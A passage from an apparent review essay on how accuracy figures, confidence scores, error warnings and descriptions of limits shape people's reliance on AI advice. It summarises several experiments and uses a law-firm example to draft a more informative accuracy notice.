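A professional might also resist wrong advice because she understands how such systems work. Suresh and colleagues tested this by giving all participants 22 questions on logic, mathematics and machine learning before the main tasks. The questions ranged from the difference between correlation and causation to methods that only specialists would know.

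Without recommendations, accuracy differed little between the knowledge groups on either the animal or the crowd questions. Seeing a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy from 71% to 35% on the crowd questions and from 58% to 22% on the animal questions. Across both tasks, participants rejected 28.7% of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the right ones.

The 19 people with the highest scores in both mathematics and machine learning did significantly better on these questions than three of the other four groups, but they also followed many wrong recommendations. Their accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount only when they had to watch all the videos about the system, although with 19 people the experiment could detect only large effects.

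Mathematical ability may have mattered as much as knowledge of machine learning. Among people with a moderate knowledge of machine learning, those with stronger mathematical ability were significantly better at resisting wrong recommendations after watching the videos. Some wrong recommendations came with warning signs, such as a very low probability for both animals. After watching a video that showed those numbers, people who were good at mathematics generally became more sceptical and people who were weaker at it became more trusting, but only two of these differences were statistically significant.

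More participants with low machine-learning scores called themselves experts than participants with medium or high scores. A firm therefore could not have identified the people more resistant to the figure's influence by asking who was an expert.

A lawyer's expertise differs from what Suresh and colleagues measured, which was knowledge of machine learning. They did not seek out specialists in leopards or crowds. A lawyer who knows the law of assignment can compare the assistant's reading with her own, which knowledge of machine learning would not let her do. The effect of confidence in the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggests that her legal knowledge helps when she is already sure of the answer, and much less when she is not.

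Some evidence suggests that subject knowledge alone does not ensure that people use a system's advice well. Suresh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more detailed explanations led physicians to trust a clinical decision aid more, even when its suggestions were wrong. That study varied the explanations, not the stated accuracy. In the diagnosis study that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors using a language model did worse than the model did alone.

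None of these studies gave practising professionals a language model's benchmark score and recorded whether they accepted each of its answers. Hardy and colleagues asked practitioners about scores but did not observe their decisions. Suresh and colleagues did observe decisions, but on tasks outside the participants' professions. Jones and colleagues studied students and online workers, and report that earlier research on persuasion by language models had not systematically varied the system's stated or observed accuracy. We can therefore only guess, from experiments on other people, how much a stated accuracy of 90% would sway a lawyer reading a contract.

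### Which mistakes come to light

Whether experience can correct that 90% depends on which of the assistant's mistakes the professional finds out about. Programmers are among the best placed to notice mistakes. If code doesn't run, they find out within seconds, often from a message that points to the faulty line, and automated tests catch some of the code that runs but does the wrong thing. Three of the 20 statistical programs that Perrett and colleagues collected didn't run. But when a program runs and produces plausible wrong numbers, the user sees no error message, and a security flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

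Legal work also has both kinds of error. A lawyer can discover an invented case in a minute by searching for it in a legal database, but that search won't reveal a missed precedent, because a memo may look complete without it. She will learn of the omission if the other side or the judge raises it, perhaps months later, but she may never learn of it if the dispute settles first.

Even an easily checked error can come to light late if nobody checks. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin mention, a federal court sanctioned the attorneys for filing AI-invented legal authorities that one search would have exposed.

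Jones and colleagues describe two further obstacles. Feedback can reflect other causes, as when a business decision goes badly for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it. Similarly, a patient may recover after the wrong treatment. Sometimes there is no feedback at all, because the question is never settled.

Undetected errors can make a system look better than it is. Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of the lawyer's clauses, and only a quarter of its errors are ever discovered. She will learn of five errors in every 100 answers, so the assistant will seem to be right 95% of the time. She will then conclude that the vendor's figure of 90% was too low.

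The firm can supply the missing feedback by checking a random sample of answers, including those that nobody doubts. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment could learn from four answers because some assistants were always right and others always wrong. The difference between 90% and 80% accuracy is much harder to detect. The firm would need to check about 70 answers to have a four-in-five chance of discovering that a stated 90% is really 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A lawyer who checked one answer a week would need 16 months, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the model.

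## Whether other information guides reliance better

Checking a random sample of answers gives the firm a better estimate of average accuracy, but the lawyer still has to guess which answers are wrong. Researchers have also tried giving people a confidence score for each answer, a warning about errors, a description of the system's limits, or practice at finding its mistakes. Any of these can raise or lower reliance, but they are useful only if they help people follow the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

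Studies that measure only one of these can mislead. Suppose the assistant is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the lawyer overrides 9 of its right answers and 3 of its wrong ones. She ends up with 84 right answers (81 + 3). If a warning makes her twice as likely to override any answer, right or wrong, she overrides 18 right answers and 6 wrong ones. She catches twice as many errors but ends up with only 78 right answers. If a different warning helps her spot errors, so that she overrides 6 wrong answers and still only 9 right ones, she ends up with 87. A study that counted only the errors she caught would rate the two warnings equally.

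### Confidence scores beside a stated accuracy

Vendors could show a confidence score alongside the headline figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested this combination by repeating the speed-dating task with 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate and saw a confidence score beside each prediction. These scores were between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for the others. After 20 predictions, participants learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was 55% or 95%, and then made 20 more predictions.

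The table shows how much each piece of information affected people in the second half. The numbers are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations.

| | High or low confidence scores | Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | none detected | 0.15 | 0.35 |
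| Switching to the model's answer | none detected | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | none detected | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

High confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not make them follow the predictions more often. Results from the first half of the experiment were similar, with at most weak signs that confidence affected behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate. They also suspect anchoring, because participants rated how likely a prediction was to be right on the same 0 to 1 scale as the confidence score and may have started from the number they had just seen.

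The experiment doesn't show that people ignore confidence scores when deciding which answers to accept. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, whereas the lawyer would see both and use them to decide which of one assistant's answers to accept and which to check. The study also measured how often people followed the model's predictions, but it didn't separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

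It does show that confidence scores don't cancel the effect of a stated accuracy. In the first half, among people whose model was doing badly, those who had read "90%" switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often than those who had read "60%", although both groups saw identical predictions and scores. If the lawyer's 90% was measured on the wrong kind of contract, putting a confidence score beside each answer won't stop the 90% from influencing her.

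### Labels that match the answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues did vary confidence from one answer to the next in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was still better than the roughly 26% that people got right alone in a pilot.

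On eight puzzles, the advice was either right and labelled high confidence or wrong and labelled low confidence, so the label matched the advice. On seven it did not match, and on the other five the system was moderately confident. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the matching puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels calibrated, but they use the word more strictly than usual. Take the earlier example of an assistant that is 98% confident on 80 clauses, 58% confident on 20, and right exactly that often. About 12 of its low-confidence answers will be right, and one or two of its high-confidence answers will be wrong. The experiment would class these 13 or so answers as miscalibrated, although the scores are perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. The 20-point gain therefore shows what happens when right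 answers are labelled high-confidence and wrong answers low-confidence, and no real system can produce only those cases.

The study also measured two kinds of mistake separately. In the table, a value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

| | Highly confident | Moderately confident | Slightly confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
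| Keeping a wrong answer after right advice | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

High-confidence labels made people more likely to accept right advice, and low-confidence labels made them more likely to reject it. High-confidence labels also led more people to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. The labels therefore affected reliance whether the advice was right or wrong, and helped only when they happened to match its quality. Participants rated advice as slightly more useful when the label matched its quality (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), but the difference in ratings between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was about five times as large (2.48 against 1.87).

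The matching and mismatched labels appeared on different puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. Everyone saw labels throughout, so the experiment can't establish whether labels are better than no labels. The label pointed in the right direction on eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, hardly better than chance.

### Scores against no scores

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, compared advice with and without confidence scores. They had 135 people each sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. After a first answer, participants saw advice from one of three image classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Half the participants saw only the classifier's top choice. The rest saw every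 category that was plausible according to the classifier, in darker green where its confidence was higher. Everyone learned the right answer after each photograph.

| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a right final answer | Effect on the odds of changing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | down 23% | up 56% |
| About as accurate | none detected | up 41% |
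| More accurate than people | up 14% | down 30% |

These effects on accuracy are small. If 80% of final answers had been right without the display, 14% higher odds would raise that to about 82%, and 23% lower odds would reduce it to about 75%. With the best classifier, people changed their answers less often but did better, so measuring only reliance would have missed the improvement. The display probably helped them ignore some of the classifier's weaker suggestions.

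Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier misled people because its confidence scores were also the worst calibrated, but they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The two displays also differed in more than confidence, because only one showed alternatives. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 participants. The published margins of error are about as narrow as they would be if every answer had come from a different person, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

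Some researchers dispute that scores should be honest. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and others in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions. This makes sense if people give high probabilities too little weight. But a lawyer who checks every clause with more than a 5% chance of error needs the true number. If the vendor raised 92% to 97% to encourage her, she would stop checking clauses that have an 8% chance of error.

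Providing accurate confidence scores takes the firm some work. Suppose 2% of the assistant's high-confidence answers are wrong. The firm would have to check about 235 of them to have a four-in-five chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the share is below 5%. It would also have to repeat the check when the vendor changed the model or when the firm's lawyers began using the assistant for a different kind of contract.

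### Whether language models can supply the scores

A language model can easily state its confidence in words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether such statements are informative. They prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to include phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in their answers to nearly 7,500 MMLU questions in each of five languages. Human raters sorted GPT-4o's phrases by strength, and classifiers trained on those ratings sorted the other models' phrases.

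How sure an answer sounded would have given a lawyer little help in judging whether it was right. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, while the two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used. About 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for the Llama models.

Bilingual participants then read hard geography questions, each with the opening words of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

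| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated share both wrong and relied on | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The multiplication assumes that people can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In this experiment they couldn't, because they saw only the opening words and not the answer. A lawyer who read the assistant's whole explanation might reject some of the wrong answers, or might find them more persuasive.

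GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese answers, but participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A firm with offices in London and Tokyo therefore can't assume that the same phrase will produce the same caution in both. According to Rathi and colleagues, models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, and people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

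These models date from 2024. The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were better calibrated, but on general research tasks their confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is what the lawyer needs.

A vendor could instead score an answer by how well it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question, though this would miss errors the model repeats and multiply the cost of each answer. A firm could still test either kind of score on its own contracts. If high-scoring answers are right much more often than low-scoring ones, the score is useful for that work, however it performs on a public benchmark.

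### Warnings about error

A general warning that AI can make mistakes fits in one sentence and requires no measurement. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments set in an imaginary clinic. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a made-up disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. In the main phase, a simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which were the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants could catch these errors by looking at the cells.

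In the first experiment, 175 university students read one of three descriptions. One said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another said that 80% were correct, and the third left out accuracy. The researchers divided the samples on which the AI was wrong into blocks of five. In the second block, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group told nothing about accuracy. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, or later when people worked without the AI.

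The data don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly in any block, and in the second block the difference was close to zero (p = 0.997). The "80% correct" group also didn't differ significantly from the group without information, so its result lies somewhere between the other two.

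Participants later estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 17% of the time. People who had received no information guessed 22% on average, those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. Guesses in the last group varied much more, and a few people may have entered the percentage correct by mistake. The group without information had the most accurate estimate but followed the wrong advice most often, so knowing roughly how often the system failed evidently didn't help them recognize when to check its advice more carefully.

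Vicente and Matute also tested a general warning about AI errors and biases, with no percentage. In the second experiment, people who read it were less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In the third, the warning also gave some protection, but people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. A warning under the lawyer's assistant may reduce the harm from its mistakes but not eliminate that harm.

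The first experiment mainly measured errors on samples where the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether warned people also rejected more of the AI's good advice. Any such effect was probably small in this task, because anyone in doubt could look at the cells again. It would be larger for a lawyer who had to read 40 pages to settle her doubt. She may also learn to ignore a permanent warning, because it applies equally to every clause.

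Earlier research on wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a 2005 study in which "80% correct" and "20% incorrect" led people to use a diagnostic aid differently, and later work by Kim and Song that found no difference between the two wordings. In Kim and Song's research, either version made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than no information did. Wording also affected professionals in several studies, where physicians were more likely to choose surgery when they read survival rates than when they read the equivalent death rates, although those studies concerned treatments, not software.

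### Descriptions of a system's limits

A more specific warning could explain what makes the system fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 UK adults and a real classifier for skin lesions. Participants judged 15 of its predictions. For each, they saw the lesion, a melanoma score, a reliability score that showed how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

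One group saw no example predictions before starting. A second saw examples in which the system was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unsure, and a fourth saw one of each. The last group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

The description of limits had small and inconsistent effects on how people rated individual predictions. It had no significant effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trusted AI to begin with. Showing examples of the system at its best rather than at its worst made no detectable difference. People's ratings also didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases, but nobody told them which predictions had been right.

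Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand, but this depends on the measure. The researchers divided the cases into five sets and compared people's trust with the system's performance on the set they saw. The choice of set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the introduction explained about 3% more. However, the system performed better on some sets than others, so this gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the choice of set explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5% more.

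The study recorded ratings, not decisions to accept or reject a diagnosis. Participants gave almost the same numbers when rating their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its probable accuracy, so they may not have distinguished between the three. The disclosure was also hard to act on, because someone who learns that blurring can change a prediction still has to judge whether a given photograph is blurred enough to matter. A warning that the assistant often misses amendments is easier to act on, because the lawyer knows what to look for and can usually tell whether a contract has been amended.

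Before the firm can write that sentence, it has to find the pattern by sorting the assistant's errors and testing enough amended contracts to be sure. Reading that amendments are the weak point may also lead her to check unamended contracts less carefully, though most of the assistant's errors could be there. If a tenth of her questions concern amended contracts and the assistant gets 30% of those wrong, they account for only 3 of the 10 errors in every 100 answers.

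### Practice at finding mistakes

In the hotel-review experiment by He and colleagues, participants learned about the system's weaknesses by looking for them. The software highlighted ten words in each practice review and coloured them by whether they made the review look fake or genuine. Participants judged the system's verdict and corrected the colours, then learned which words they had missed.

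Accuracy fell after the practice, and both kinds of appropriate reliance got worse. When people started with a wrong answer and the system was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the practice and 30% afterwards. When they started with the right answer and the system was wrong, they kept their own 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards.

The results suggest that the exercise didn't help, but they don't show that it backfired. A control group of 57 people worked through the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without corrections or feedback, and their change in reliance did not differ significantly from that of the groups that practised. Tiredness or a harder second round could explain part of the decline.

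Participants also reported high mental effort, and the whole study took them 51 minutes on average, when the researchers had expected 30. A law firm might do better with practice cases drawn from its own contracts in which, unlike in these practice reviews, the assistant is wrong about as often as it is in real work.

### More informative summaries

A vendor that wants to keep a summary figure could at least report separate error rates for "yes" and "no" answers, which are closer to the lawyer's decision. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" to 60 of 100 questions and "no" to 40, and that 8 of the yeses and 2 of the noes are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but the error rate is 13% for a "yes", which is the answer the lawyer has, and 5% for a "no". The vendor can calculate these rates from its existing test results if it has kept them. They are less precise than the overall rate and, like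 the share of false alarms, change with how common each answer is in her work.

Accuracy figures for each type of task are closer still to the user's own case, but people may not use them. Participants in Suresh and colleagues' experiment showed no sign of responding to the separate figures they heard, though those figures differed only modestly. A lawyer might react more strongly to "wrong on 30 in 100 amended contracts". She might also overlook it in a table of 20 contract types, so the product should show her only the row that applies to her clause.

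Counts such as "10 wrong in 100" could also help users work out how many of a tool's alarms will be false. However, none of these experiments compared a count with a percentage, so the idea that counts would improve reliance on AI is a guess.

A summary should also include the share of questions the assistant declined. Suppose the assistant with 98% confidence on 80 clauses and 58% on 20 now declines the 20. It gets about 78 of the other 80 right. The vendor could advertise 98% accuracy on the questions it answered, while a customer who counted every question would find 78%. Both figures are correct, but the lawyer has to read 20 clauses herself, and a vendor could raise the advertised figure further by having the assistant decline more. Stating the share declined alongside the accuracy keeps the higher figure from misleading customers. It doesn't protect the lawyer from the one or two wrong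 answers among the 80, which she may check less carefully because the assistant appears to decline the questions it can't answer reliably.

### Rewriting the notice

Suppose the firm has checked 500 of the assistant's answers on its own contracts and found 50 wrong. The assistant marked 100 answers as low confidence, and 42 of them were wrong. Of the other 400, 8 were wrong. Fifty of the questions concerned amended contracts, and 15 of those answers were wrong. Under the assistant's "yes" about the supply agreement, "90% accurate" could become:

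> The assistant has low confidence in this answer. In our tests, 42 in 100 answers like this were wrong. Read the clause before you rely on it. This contract has an amendment. The assistant got 30 in 100 questions about amended contracts wrong. Check what the amendment changed. Overall, 10 in 100 answers were wrong (500 answers on this firm's contracts, checked in September 2026).

The table shows how much support each part has. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described in this section tested it.

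| Part of the notice | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| A confidence label on the answer | Some. Labels changed which advice people accepted, but they helped only when they separated right answers from wrong ones. |
| The error rate for answers with that label | Untested. |
| Errors instead of successes | Weak. "20% wrong" did better than no information in one block of samples, but not detectably better than "80% correct". |
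| A warning about amended contracts | Weak. General warnings reduced some errors, but a description of limits had little effect on ratings, and accuracy by question type had no visible effect on reliance. |
| Counts out of 100 | Untested. |
| The source, size and date of the test | Untested. |
| Instructions to read the clause and the amendment | Untested. |

The untested parts have other justifications. The lawyer needs the error rate to know what "low confidence" means, since even researchers disagree about such labels. Fregosi and colleagues note that one study treated 75% confidence as high and another treated it as medium. She can use the source and date to judge whether the figure fits her work. The instruction to read the clause is included because people in Fregosi and colleagues' results often rejected right advice when the system sounded unsure. In the firm's test, 58 of the 100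 low-confidence answers were right, so she should check such an answer rather than assume it is wrong.

For a high-confidence answer on an unamended contract, the notice could be cut to two lines saying that 2 in 100 answers like this were wrong and giving the overall result. For a high-confidence answer on an amended contract, she would see two error rates, 2 in 100 for high-confidence answers and 30 in 100 for amended contracts. The test has too few answers that fall into both categories to give a reliable combined rate, so it is safer to go by the higher rate and check the answer. The rate for amended contracts is also uncertain, because 15 errors in 50 answers give a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%.

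The firm could test the whole notice by showing it to some lawyers and "90% accurate" to others. It would need separate counts of the wrong answers each group caught and the right answers each group rejected. If the notice raised the share of wrong answers caught from 50% to 70%, the firm would need about 93 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 10 errors in every 100 answers, that means about 930 answers per group, and more if some lawyers are much more careful than others. Using old contracts with known errors would make the test faster, as long as the errors weren't common enough to make the lawyers unusually suspicious.
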